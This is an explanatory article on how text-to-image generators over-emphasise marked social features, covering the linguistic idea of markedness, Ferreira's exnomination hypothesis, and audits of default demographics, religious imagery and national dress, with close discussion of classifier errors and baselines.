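# How image generators over-emphasise marked social features, and how this amplifies bias

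## What it means for a social feature to be marked

Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL-E and Google's Imagen, are AI systems that draw a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "a person" gives no sex, age, skin colour, clothing or place, but the picture will still show all of them. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images for "person" with its images for prompts such as "person from India" and "person from Africa". It found that the unspecified person came out light-skinned, Western and male.

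A social feature is marked when people treat it as worth mentioning. They leave other features unsaid because those pass as normal. When an image prompt names a group, more than the face can change. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts containing the word "African" often led DALL-E to draw poorer people and run-down surroundings. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2024) treats this result as one case of a wider pattern.

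### From grammar to social groups

The idea of markedness comes from linguistics. English speakers add an -s to a singular noun to make it plural, so the plural is marked and the singular is unmarked. "Lioness" is likewise marked by an ending that "lion" lacks. Roman Jakobson, one of the Prague linguists who developed the notion, observed in 1932 that a marked form indicates a feature, while the unmarked form leaves open whether the feature is present. For example, "lion" can refer to an animal of either sex, but "lioness" refers only to a female.

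The word "lion" can refer to either sex, but most people who hear it probably picture a mane. An image generator given a vague prompt is in a similar position. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two commercial generators, cites experiments in which people who heard a generic masculine form tended to think of men, even when the experimenters had told them that it covered everyone.

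According to *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss extended the concept of markedness beyond grammar, and in 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh applied it to gender and race. She noted that masculinity tends to be the default gender, and that American texts usually refer to white people without mentioning their race but often give other people a racial label.

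Which feature is marked depends on the setting. "Ant" is a plainer form than "ants", but people usually see ants in groups, so in that respect the plural is the ordinary case. Similarly, being a woman is noteworthy among chief executives but not among midwives. Cheng and colleagues accept that any socially powerful group may be the default in some setting. For English-language models, they chose "white" and "man" because earlier studies had found those defaults in web data. Their method therefore assumes who is unmarked and measures what follows from that assumption.

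The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described people from marked groups in clearly different terms from people in the default group. The researchers asked for 2,700 self-descriptions of imagined individuals from 15 combinations of race and gender, then looked for words that statistically separated each marked group from the default. A word counted as distinctive of Asian women only if it separated their descriptions from those of white people and also from those of men. In one GPT-4 description, a white man has light blue eyes and pale skin that reddens in the sun. In another, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes that hold "the stories and secrets of my ancestry". Both texts mention bodily features, but only the woman's are presented as signs of her heritage.

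In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) apply markedness to cultures, treating an English prompt that names no country as the unmarked case. They call high markedness "not inherently problematic", since a system should produce different outputs for different places. They are concerned about asymmetry, where naming some countries triggers heavy elaboration while naming others leaves the result close to the default.

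Papers use "marked" differently, and at least one reverses its usual meaning. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) assigns "high markedness" to white faces because CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, tends to favour the plain caption "a photo of a person" for them. In the ordinary sense, these faces are unmarked.

### Exnomination

The French critic Roland Barthes described the same asymmetry from the side of the people who benefit from it. In *Mythologies* he defined the bourgeoisie as "the social class which does not want to be named". Its tastes and habits had spread through French newspapers, films, cooking and weddings until people saw them as normal life and no longer thought of them as bourgeois. Barthes called this loss of a name "ex-nomination", now usually written "exnomination".

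Two imagined newspaper headlines show how marking works. When a white, middle-class man kills two people, the headline might be "Two slain in bar fight". When the killer is a Muslim immigrant, it might be "Sudanese Muslim slays two citizens in bar fight". Someone who reads hundreds of true headlines like these may come to connect violence with Muslim immigrants but never with white, middle-class men.

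Exnomination can also be built into equipment. The film scholar Richard Dyer argued that manufacturers developed film stock, cameras and lighting using the white face as the standard. Photographers later assumed the results were fixed properties of the medium. Nobody had to intend this outcome for it to last, and the same could be true of a model trained on other people's photographs and captions.

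### Two problems with one switch

Marinus Ferreira, a philosopher at Macquarie University, had already used exnomination with colleagues to study how DALL-E depicts religious people. His 2024 paper develops it into a broader hypothesis. He observes that most criticism of image generators concerns harmful stereotypes of certain groups, and neglects the absence of those same groups from ordinary scenes, where a dominant group represents everybody.

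Ferreira defines a marked feature as a characteristic that stands out as unusual or noteworthy in a given social setting. He proposes that the model over-represents the dominant group when a prompt contains no marked feature, and the group people associate with the feature when it contains one. The feature need not be a demographic word. In his own small test, the only non-white poet among 20 appeared at a "cultural festival".

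An abstract in the conference programme of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, AAP (2026), applies the framework to generative AI as a whole. On this account, a marked feature also prompts special treatment, "for good or ill", and AI systems respond to it by changing the demographics they portray, sometimes radically. The abstract lists no speaker, and its July 2026 date is doubtful because AAP's schedule for the same days includes a welcome to the 2025 conference.

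Frequency alone could produce the switch that the basic hypothesis attributes to markedness. Photographs of cultural festivals probably contain more non-white people than photographs of poets in cafés, so a model that merely copied the frequencies in its data would show the same switch. Linguists have had a similar dispute. Joseph Greenberg took frequency to be the main thing that makes a form unmarked, and critics objected that a form can be rare across the world's languages but common within one of them. For image generators, markedness adds to the explanation only if the marked feature shifts the output further than the frequencies in the training data would, or if it changes what people write in captions in the first place.

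### From caption to picture

*EmergencyBias* (2026) outlines how that machinery has changed. Early systems mainly used variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two older kinds of image-producing neural network. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and Imagen then greatly improved image quality and the match between picture and prompt. Newer systems such as Nano Banana, Qwen-Image, FLUX and Seedream interpret prompts better and give users more control. The steps from training to finished picture are easiest to follow in a diffusion model.

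Developers first collect captioned images, mostly from the internet, and train the model on the statistical links between words and visual features. These links depend on what caption writers thought worth mentioning and what they left out.

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated, a step known as prompt revision. Urman and colleagues report that users typically cannot turn this off. Developers who use the system's programming interface can read the rewritten prompt, but people who use the website cannot.

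Next, a text encoder splits the prompt into small pieces and turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Pieces with similar meanings lie close together, and the surrounding words shift each piece's position. These vectors, called embeddings, carry associations learned in training, so "judge" may lie nearer to words for some kinds of people than to others.

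The image generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, steered by the embeddings. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different. Many models also use guidance, a sampling method that pushes the image towards what the model would draw with the prompt and away from what it would draw without it. Guidance could plausibly exaggerate whatever the prompt names.

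A prompt never specifies every part of an image, so the system fills in the rest with what its training makes likely. A skew in the image may come from the captions, the rewriting, the encoder or the drawing itself. Urman and colleagues point out that auditors who examine only the final images cannot tell which stage to repair.

### Why Ferreira expects exaggeration

Ferreira attributes this over-emphasis to the embeddings, which he argues will contain an especially strong link between a social category and any feature that marks it. When the system fills in an underspecified picture, that link outweighs weaker ones, and the output can show the feature more than the original data did.

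Ferreira supports this with cases that harm nobody. Language models exaggerate the distinctive features of dialects they are asked to write in, including prestigious ones. A study of academic peer reviews found that language models used words like "commendable" and "meticulous" at far higher rates. Because exaggeration occurs in both harmless and harmful cases, he concludes that it comes from how the systems work and that developers cannot remove it by filtering out offensive material. He describes the model as "inherently liable to overemphasise socially marked features" of anything it portrays.

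That is much stronger than the claim that marked features switch a model between two kinds of bias. The harmless cases make a shared technical cause plausible, but they don't rule out several separate causes. For instance, the inflated vocabulary in peer reviews may come more from the training stage in which human raters reward certain styles than from any property of embeddings. "Inherently" also extends the claim to every model and every marked feature, so a system that drew a marked group without exaggeration, and without special correction, would count against it. In Ferreira's exploratory study, one person classified 80 images from one system. His claim is best read as a hypothesis to be tested.

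### Skewed defaults, over-emphasis and amplification

Testing whether over-emphasis amplifies bias requires separating three things that discussions of bias often conflate. A model has a skewed default when it favours some groups in response to prompts that don't specify one. It over-emphasises marked features when it shows the features associated with a marked group more often or more strongly than the prompt or reality warrants. It amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than a stated baseline, usually the training data.

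A model can have a skewed default without amplifying the skew in its training data. Suppose that 80% of the training images for "software developer" show men. A model that draws men 80% of the time reproduces that skew, while one that draws men 95% of the time amplifies it.

Suppose a user asks for "an Indian woman at work" and nine in ten images show a sari. If far fewer Indian women wear saris in the jobs shown, the model over-emphasises the sari. Whether it also amplifies bias depends on the training images. If nine in ten training images of Indian women at work showed saris too, the model has reproduced the photographers' emphasis without adding to it.

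Published definitions differ slightly. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) separates representation bias, where outputs favour some demographic groups, from stereotyping bias, where a group is shown with roles, clothing or settings that the prompt did not request. It defines amplification bias as a shift in proportions away from the training data. As worded, this would include a shift towards balance, so a model that drew women as half of all developers in the example above would qualify, even though it had reduced the skew. Complaints about amplification are usually about skews that grow.

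*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image models, uses the term "implicit generative bias" for what a model draws when the prompt does not specify sex, race or age. It also distinguishes "ignorance", which it attributes to some groups hardly appearing in the training data, from "discrimination", where a model associates high status with privileged groups and negative terms with marginalised ones. A neutral prompt for a picture of a business meeting can reveal both, since the model may leave a group out altogether or include its members only as assistants.

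These distinctions affect what a given result can prove. An auditor who finds that 95% of the developers a model draws are men, and compares that with employment statistics, has measured how far the model's default departs from the labour market. Without the training data, the auditor cannot yet tell whether the model amplified a bias in it. Ferreira offers markedness as part of the reason models exceed the bias in their training data, but his test compared images with American employment figures and earlier results, so it could not show that they do.

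### Why a technology conference has no correct mix

A feature can be over-represented only relative to some right amount, and many prompts don't have one. Ferreira uses the example of "a technology conference". A conference in Silicon Valley might have a different demographic mix from one in Nairobi, and the prompt gives neither place nor date. Without such details, he argues, there is no set standard for judging the image.

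Averaging over all the technology conferences in the world would not give a single standard, because an average over events differs from an average over attendees, and both differ from the mix in photographs that people post online. The prompt doesn't specify which of these to use. Researchers often use figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which give them a clear standard for occupations. But using these figures assumes a US setting when the prompt didn't mention one, and that assumption is itself an unmarked default.

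None of this shows that the models are unbiased. A single picture of white men at a conference is unobjectionable, since such conferences exist, but it is a problem if a thousand pictures from the same prompt all show white men, because the prompt could also describe a conference in Nairobi. Ferreira proposes looking for patterns in the errors by examining which details in a prompt make a group appear, which make it disappear, and whether these effects follow existing social inequalities. Researchers can study that without agreeing on a correct percentage. The 2026 survey likewise treats bias as a descriptive measurement, such as a gap between groups, and reserves the word "fairness" for work that sets a norm or a pass mark. A claim that a model draws too many of some group still needs a baseline, because the same thousand images can look skewed or accurate depending on which baseline is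 used.

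## Who is drawn when the prompt names no group

The most direct way to find a model's unmarked default is to ask for a person many times with a neutral prompt, one that leaves the feature under study unstated, and count who appears in the images. As with the technology conference, there is no correct mix to compare the count against, but several of the defaults are so lopsided that no plausible baseline would match them.

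Researchers have tested prompts that name no group for about as long as image generators have been public. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-EVAL*, put 83 professions into a template such as "a person who works as a nurse", used software to label gender and skin tone, and measured how far the results were from an even split. All three models they tested for bias leaned male. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tried "person" with no profession. Men made up 70% of DALL-E 2's 50 images, while women made up 66% of Stable Diffusion's. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan used CLIP to score how closely the "person" images matched those for other prompts. "Man" scored 0.64, "woman" 0.59 and "person of nonbinary gender" 0.41. Europe scored 0.71 and Africa 0.43, so the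 evidence was much stronger for a Western default than for a male one.

### Two commercial systems with opposite defaults

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood on 28 January 2026. He used four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". He added "photorealistic" to each phrase to steer the systems away from cartoons. He requested 400 images per phrase from each system, 3,200 in all, using default settings, and did not filter the results.

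Balestri then ran the images through DeepFace, a software library that estimates gender, race and age from a face. It labelled 96.4% of the people white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT Image). It found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's 1,600, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT Image's pictures. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) puts white people at about 11% of the world's population. The 96% is also far above the white share of the United States, which may be a fairer comparison for an English prompt. The people were also young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image. Children and old people seldom appeared.

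On gender the two systems went in opposite directions. DeepFace labelled 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT Image's as men. The wording made little difference to Gemini and a great deal to GPT Image:

| Prompt | Labelled men, Gemini | Labelled men, GPT Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% |

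GPT Image went from drawing mostly men to drawing 72.5% women when the prompt said "someone". Pooling the two systems gives 61.5% women, but this mild lean doesn't accurately describe either system.

Balestri measured skin tone separately from race. His program corrected each image for lighting, masked out the eyes, lips and eyebrows, and matched the remaining skin to standard colour scales. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from palest to darkest, roughly nine in ten of the people GPT Image drew fell into the two lightest types. Gemini produced a wider range of skin tones. For the prompt "a person", 71% of its images showed skin of type III or darker, although DeepFace classified nearly all of the people Gemini drew as white.

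He also reports that women had darker skin than men on average, and suggests this is partly because the systems often give women blush and warm make-up. The GPT Image results don't fit that explanation well, because the prompt "someone" produced mostly women, yet had the lightest average skin tone of the four prompts on one of the scales. The overall link may come largely from Gemini, which drew about three-quarters of the women and also drew darker skin.

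### Errors in the gender and race labels

All of these results except those for skin tone depend on DeepFace, which is the study's weak point. DeepFace assigns each face one of two genders and one of a handful of races, and it was trained mainly on real photographs. Wei and colleagues found that it classified gender correctly for 81% of 40,000 generated faces, compared with 99% for FairFace, a rival tool. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for images from two open models, with 93% for DeepFace and over 99% for FairFace.

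An error rate alone doesn't show which gender is mislabelled more often. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepFace's gender labels with Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts that specified men or women. DeepFace recognised 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women. Mislabelling women as men could inflate GPT Image's male majority, but it could not have produced Gemini's female majority.

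But the error can't be quite that large on GPT Image's pictures. DeepFace labelled 72.5% of the "someone" images as women, which would be impossible if it missed half of all women and almost never mistook a man for one. If it recognised only 72.5% of women throughout, the lowest rate the "someone" figure allows, the true share of women across GPT Image's pictures would be about 40% instead of 29%. The images for "a person" would then be split almost evenly between men and women, while those for "a human being" and "an individual" would still be about 99% and 90% male. GPT Image's male default is therefore secure for "a human being" and "an individual" but doubtful for "a person", the phrase auditors use most.

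Some evidence favours DeepFace. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used it on 8,000 images of people in 20 jobs, made with four generations of Stable Diffusion. One of them labelled 50 images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. But only about a dozen of those 50 probably came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model on which Doh and colleagues found the problem, so the check could easily have missed it.

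The race labels need caution for a different reason. Classifiers confuse Latino and Middle Eastern faces with other groups so often that *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* leaves both categories out. The 19 human raters in one of Wei and colleagues' checks recognised white, Black and Asian faces between 89% and 97% of the time, but frequently mixed up Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. Some of the people DeepFace labelled white might look Latino or Middle Eastern to a viewer, so the exact figure of 96% isn't very reliable. Classifier errors are much less likely to explain the near-absence of Black and Asian people.

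### The unmarked gender depends on the model and the wording

Balestri's results for race match what Ferreira's hypothesis predicts for a prompt with no marked feature, but the results for gender do not, at least for Gemini. Balestri suggests that Google may have tuned its system to counteract a male bias in the training data and overcorrected, while GPT Image stayed closer to unfiltered material from the internet. This is a guess, since he had access only to the images. Ferreira's hypothesis is difficult to test on commercial products because a developer's correction can hide or reverse whatever default the training data produced, and outsiders can't tell how much correction there has been.

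Some models from outside Google also draw mostly women by default. Wei and colleagues requested 1,000 portraits of "a person" from each of eight openly available models. The share of women ranged from 3% for Proteus to 95% for SANA. Race varied less. Most of the models over-represented white people, although about 90% of the faces from the Chinese model Hunyuan were Asian. Another Chinese model, Kolors, drew 46% women when the prompt was in English and 0.3% when it was in Chinese, even though the Chinese prompt contained no marker of gender. Three other Chinese models showed no such drop, so the cause is presumably in Kolors rather than the Chinese language.

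The default also changes between versions of the same model. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion and found 77% men in the two oldest, 81% in the next and 70% in the newest. They described each job in five gender-neutral ways, such as "a headshot of a surgeon" and "a person working as a surgeon", and the share of men varied more between these phrasings in the newest version than in the oldest.

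The unmarked gender differs between image generators. It is "man" for GPT Image 1.5 when the prompt says "a human being", and "woman" for Gemini Flash 2.5 Image. Cheng and colleagues' method for language models fixes the default group in advance, so it would start from the wrong group if applied to Gemini's images. An auditor has to measure the default for each model, using several prompt wordings, before deciding which features count as departures from it.

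Balestri attributes GPT Image's reversal on "someone" to the word's female associations inside the model. Prompt revision could also cause the reversal if the rewriting step tends to turn "someone" into a woman, and his study design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Everyday activities, places, objects and jobs

Outside audits, probably few people ask for just "a human being". In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) placed the unspecified person in ordinary situations. Their 3,217 prompts covered 737 places, 500 objects, 575 occupations and 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had reported doing. They phrased each prompt in five ways, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Each of five open models, two from the Flux family and three versions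 of Stable Diffusion, generated 40 images for each phrasing, about 3.2 million in total.

One program found each person in an image and cut them out. A second program labelled the person's gender from the cut-out, so a kitchen or garage in the background was less likely to influence the label. The second program made one mistake on 229 test images that people had already labelled, which makes these labels more trustworthy than DeepFace's.

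The researchers discarded images that showed nobody, where the gender was unclear, or that included both men and women, leaving 2,293,295. The last exclusion means that pictures of couples shopping together would not count towards the figure for shopping, even if a model drew them often.

They then grouped similar prompts and averaged the share of images showing women across the five models. The table gives some of the highest and lowest groups of each type.

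| Type of prompt | Groups with the most women | Groups with the fewest women |
|---|---|---|
| All activities | baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83%, baking 76% | football 2%, car maintenance 8%, gaming 9%, watching television 13% |
| Household chores | laundry 68%, dishes 66%, making the bed 65% | outside work 5%, mowing the lawn 15% |
| Work and money | teaching 63%, work with animals 62%, writing 59% | general money matters 24%, regular work 34% |
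| Places | schools 68%, childcare 60% | car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Jobs | nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | installation 0%, construction 1% |

The models drew men more often overall, and women were the majority mainly when the activity or object was stereotypically feminine. Most object prompts produced somewhat fewer women than men. Occupation prompts gave more extreme results, and most produced almost only men. Studies of image generators have concentrated on occupations, where the skew is worst.

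None of these prompts names a gender, but adding an activity, as in "a person crocheting", changes which gender the models draw by default, much as Ferreira says a marked feature does. Frequency could again explain much of this, since women do more of the childcare and men more of the lawn-mowing. Gaming is better evidence that something beyond frequency is involved. Girrbach and colleagues cite research finding that the idea of gamers as mostly male is more stereotype than fact, yet the models drew men in about nine in ten of their gaming images. Even so, the photographs that people post of gamers may be just as skewed towards men.

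The researchers could compare the images with statistics only for jobs, using American workforce figures for 365 occupations. In occupations where most workers are men, the models drew an even larger male majority 79% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Where most workers are women, the models enlarged the female majority in 41% to 63% of occupations and shrank it in nearly all the rest. This is roughly what one would expect from occupational stereotypes combined with a general male default. Girrbach and colleagues call the exaggeration amplification, though they measure it against the labour market and not the training images.

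The wording mattered far less here than it did for GPT Image. Averaged over all the prompts, none of the five openings moved the results strongly towards either gender. "An individual" had the largest effect, moving them slightly towards men, while "a person" moved them slightly towards women. In Balestri's tests, both systems also drew more men for "an individual" than for "a person". Perhaps these small associations determine the gender drawn when the prompt contains nothing else, but have little effect when it also mentions something like a lawnmower.

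Ranking the prompts by how many women they produced gave a very similar order for all five models, especially for activities and occupations. Gemini and GPT Image have opposite defaults, but models can differ in how many women they draw overall and still share an order, with baby care near the top and football near the bottom. All five models came from two developers, so the similarity may not extend to other systems.

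### An earlier test with religion

In a study that preceded his 2024 paper, Ferreira and colleagues applied the idea of exnomination to religion rather than race or gender. On 25 August 2022 they gave 60 prompts to DALL-E mini, a small open imitation of OpenAI's system, and generated ten images per prompt, 600 in total. Each prompt combined one of five adjectives ("devout", "pious", "holy", "religious" and "spiritual") with one of twelve nouns, such as "person", "children" or "women". Three of the researchers independently coded each batch as Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or indistinct, and were told to choose "indistinct" unless they could reliably recognise a religion.

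The study's preregistered prediction was that recognisable Christians would appear more often than members of any other religion, even though Christians make up only 31% of the world's religious population. The results partly supported this, with Christianity the most common recognisable religion for three of the five adjectives. "Holy" mostly produced images of Christians, but "holy people" produced images of Muslims. "Pious people" produced images of Buddhists, and "spiritual" produced a good deal of Buddhist and Hindu imagery, some of it closer to Western caricature than to religious practice. Muslims, the second-largest religious group in the world, were on average the least often recognisable.

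Many images showed no sign of religion. For "devout" and "pious", the model often drew what looked like pop groups, student clubs or anime characters. The researchers speculated that one reason might be that "devout" is rare in captions, so the model relied on related words such as "devoted", which may appear in captions for pictures of fans. The coders agreed much less about "spiritual" than about "devout", because a glowing figure in the lotus position could be Hindu, Buddhist or neither.

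Small changes in wording also affected the gender of the figures. "Child" and "person" tended to produce male figures, while "children" and "people" tended to produce female ones, with exceptions in both directions.

The partial result is also hard to interpret because exnomination, taken strictly, predicts that the dominant group carries no visible label. The recognisable Christians generated for "religious person" suggest that Christianity is the model's default religion, but a Christian default could just as well look like an ordinary person with no cross or church in the image. The cautious coders would have coded that image as "indistinct", along with the pop groups and the faces too distorted to read.

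## What changes in the image when the prompt names a group

Naming a group in a prompt often changes things the user never mentioned, such as the person's clothes, house or role. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They asked Stable Diffusion for photos of men of several nationalities, each "with his car". The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were in bad condition. "An Ethiopian man" often looked malnourished, and pictures of "an Iraqi man" could include signs of war. DALL-E drew a simpler, more worn-down house beside an African man than beside an American man. When the prompt put both men beside the same house, DALL-E drew an American house in good condition.

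The person's role can change as well. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL-E showed the visibly disabled person listening to someone else who was evidently in charge. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a later policy brief by the same team, describes her as "attending a meeting rather than leading it". With "blonde" in place of "disabled", the woman led the meeting. Since "blonde" is also an added detail, the change in role comes from the word "disabled" itself, presumably because of what the model associates with it.

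Bianchi and colleagues chose these examples because they were striking, and they do not report how often the Ethiopian's car was a wreck. They did count results for household objects. They had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures of each object from a prompt that named no place, then checked whether each picture most resembled those it generated for North America, Asia or Africa. North America was the closest match for 96% of the kitchens and all of the backyards. The pictures for Africa looked the most different and showed signs of poverty. Naming Africa therefore changed the pictures far more than naming North America did.

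### Clothes that ignore the activity

A model might draw a poor house for an African man simply because it was trained on many such photographs. A harder test is to add details to the prompt that should displace the stereotype and see whether it remains. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to national dress. The researchers were studying exoticism, which over-emphasises a culture's distinctive features in ways that make the depiction less accurate. They distinguish it from the national stereotypes recorded in earlier work, such as the global study *ViSAGe* (Jha and colleagues, 2024), on the grounds that exoticism persists whatever else the prompt contains.

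The researchers first generated baseline images of a person from Sudan, with no activity specified. They then generated images of a person from Sudan playing tennis and used CLIP to turn every image into a vector. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls towards 0 as the angle between them grows. Both prompts name Sudan, so any systematic difference should come from the tennis. The score drops if the player has swapped robes for a tennis outfit, and stays high if the player is still in white robes and a turban. A high score therefore suggests that the model has dressed the person for the country and ignored the activity. In the researchers' illustration, two images with different clothes and backgrounds scored 0.37, and two that differed only in background scored 0.91.

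The study compared 13 "Global South" countries with three "Global North" ones: the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The activities included cooking, hiking, flying, buying groceries, being at home, being at work and playing three sports. The study used Stable Diffusion XL between March and May 2025, with some DALL-E 3 images for comparison. The main text reports 25 images per prompt, but an appendix describes running 480 prompts twice each, for 960 images, and it is unclear how to reconcile the two.

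The southern countries averaged 0.74 and the northern ones 0.40. The table shows the three northern countries and a selection of the southern ones.

| Country | Average similarity | Lowest activity | Highest activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.36 | at home, 0.29 | at work, 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | at home, 0.38 | cooking, 0.44 |
| Australia | 0.42 | groceries, 0.32 | cooking, 0.52 |
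| Colombia | 0.63 | flight, 0.46 | groceries, 0.79 |
| India | 0.70 | sports, 0.61 | hiking and at home, 0.76 |
| Mexico | 0.74 | flight, 0.59 | at home, 0.87 |
| Sudan | 0.81 | sports, 0.71 | hiking, 0.92 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.88 | sports, 0.73 | at home, 0.93 |

In the images, Mexicans wore sombreros to play football, cook and go to work. Egyptians wore the nemes, the striped headcloth of the pharaohs, in the kitchen and on aeroplanes. People from Papua New Guinea were shirtless and wore face paint whatever they were doing. Americans, Britons and Australians, by contrast, cooked in aprons, played golf in polo shirts and hiked with trekking poles.

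The activity made some difference in the southern countries. Sport gave the lowest score for eight of the 13, as one would expect if the model sometimes replaced the robes with sports kit, or at least drew a pitch.

### How much of the gap comes from CLIP

CLIP measures the results here and is also Stable Diffusion's text encoder. It therefore seems poorly suited to finding the model's biases, since it shares them, though Ghosh and colleagues argue that it adds no bias because Stable Diffusion already uses it. If CLIP learned from its captions to treat Sudan as the most important feature of any photograph taken there, it would rate a Sudanese cook and a Sudanese tennis player as similar even if their clothes differed. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.40 would then come from the measurement rather than the pictures. Scoring real photographs of Sudanese and American people doing the same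 things would show how large that part is, but the researchers did not do this. A second measure from an image model trained without captions would also help.

The scores reflect more than clothing. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, and they warn that CLIP's vectors also carry colour, lighting and background. The table suggests this too. Americans at home have the lowest score, 0.29, even though being at home requires no special outfit. If the scores tracked dress alone, these images should look very much like those of the plain "person from the USA". The living room in the background probably lowers the score. Similarly, a high score for Sudan might mean that the model keeps drawing the same dusty street, which would still be over-emphasis, but of the setting.

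The scores are also oddly low. Tian and colleagues, who also used Stable Diffusion XL, got averages from 0.81 to 0.90. They were comparing pictures of people with different disabilities, which one would expect to be more alike than pictures of hiking and cooking. But even the least similar of their 30,000 pairs scored 0.72, twice the American average. The two teams presumably used different versions of CLIP or processed the scores differently. A score of 0.40 is therefore informative only in comparison with other scores from the same study.

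Those differences are large and match the published pictures, so the basic finding probably holds. But the study doesn't report how many of the Mexicans wore sombreros. It would also help to separate activities where traditional dress is plausible from those where it isn't. As the researchers acknowledge, many Sudanese people do wear white robes, and somebody might reasonably wear the same robe at home and at the grocer's, but it is much harder to justify showing someone in a nemes on an aeroplane.

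### Headdresses, caste and other groups within a country

When Ghosh and colleagues added the word "Indigenous" to their American and Australian prompts, traditional ornaments and headgear replaced clothes suited to the activity. The change was clearest when they asked for people wearing caps. The images of Americans showed baseball caps, while those of Indigenous Americans still showed feathered headgear.

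The surroundings changed too. Americans at work sat at desks in offices, but Indigenous people at work handled sticks in the countryside. Americans in Parliament sat in an official chamber, while Indigenous Americans in Parliament gathered around a fire. The country is the same in each pair, so the American or Australian setting cannot explain the difference.

In India, which already scored 0.70, the images also varied with the caste, religion or region named in the prompt. A Brahmin professor, from the top of the caste hierarchy, taught in what looked like a classroom, while a Dalit professor, from the group the hierarchy excludes, taught outdoors with students on the ground. At a temple, the Brahmin was inside and the Dalit outside, which matches a discriminatory practice that Indian law forbids. A Hindu surgeon wore a scrub cap and a Muslim surgeon a religious skull-cap. People from India's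 north-east repeatedly appeared in red, and the researchers could not establish why.

All these comparisons rest on selected pictures, without similarity scores. Some of the pictures came from DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, where prompt revision may have added stereotyped words. Still, the comparisons suggest that "Indian" has its own default image, much as "person" does, and that naming a caste or a religion moves the picture away from that default.

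The same paper includes six pictures from Kalaido, an Indian image generator designed to work in 17 Indian languages as well as English. They show Indian men and women hiking, cooking, flying and playing football, and the researchers judge them free of exoticism. Being Indian is presumably unremarkable in a system built for Indian users, so Ferreira's claim that models inherently over-emphasise marked features would also predict ordinary clothes in these pictures. A fairer test of the claim would be to ask Kalaido for a Dalit or a Swede.

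### How people from eight countries rated their own images

Ghosh and colleagues chose their three northern countries because earlier work had found them closest to the default "person". They drew many of the southern ones from countries where researchers had already documented bias. The study therefore compares two extremes and leaves out places such as Switzerland, which is rich and Western but isn't treated as the default.

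*Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) covers Switzerland, Ireland, South Korea, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uganda. The researchers generated 312 images in Google's Gemini app, running each of 13 prompts three times per country, on themes such as breakfast, birthdays and family. Members of the research team and 16 other people rated the images of their own countries.

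The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning. In five of the eight groups, they complained about clothing. The garments came from the right culture but were too heavily patterned or looked like costumes, and did not match what people of that age or region wear now. This is a clear case of over-emphasis, in which the generator exaggerates a correct feature.

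Images of Western countries were also stereotyped. The Swiss raters found every one of their images stereotypical. Irish birthday parties looked like St Patrick's Day, with shamrocks and leprechaun hats, and Irish families often had alcoholic drinks. Raters in the Irish, Swiss and Mexican groups thought the images showed an American idea of their country. The Mexican raters attributed the Day of the Dead decorations, which appeared whatever the time of year, to the Pixar film *Coco*. The images may therefore present American life as ordinary and every other country as exotic, whether rich or poor. Ghosh and colleagues could not have found this with the countries they chose.

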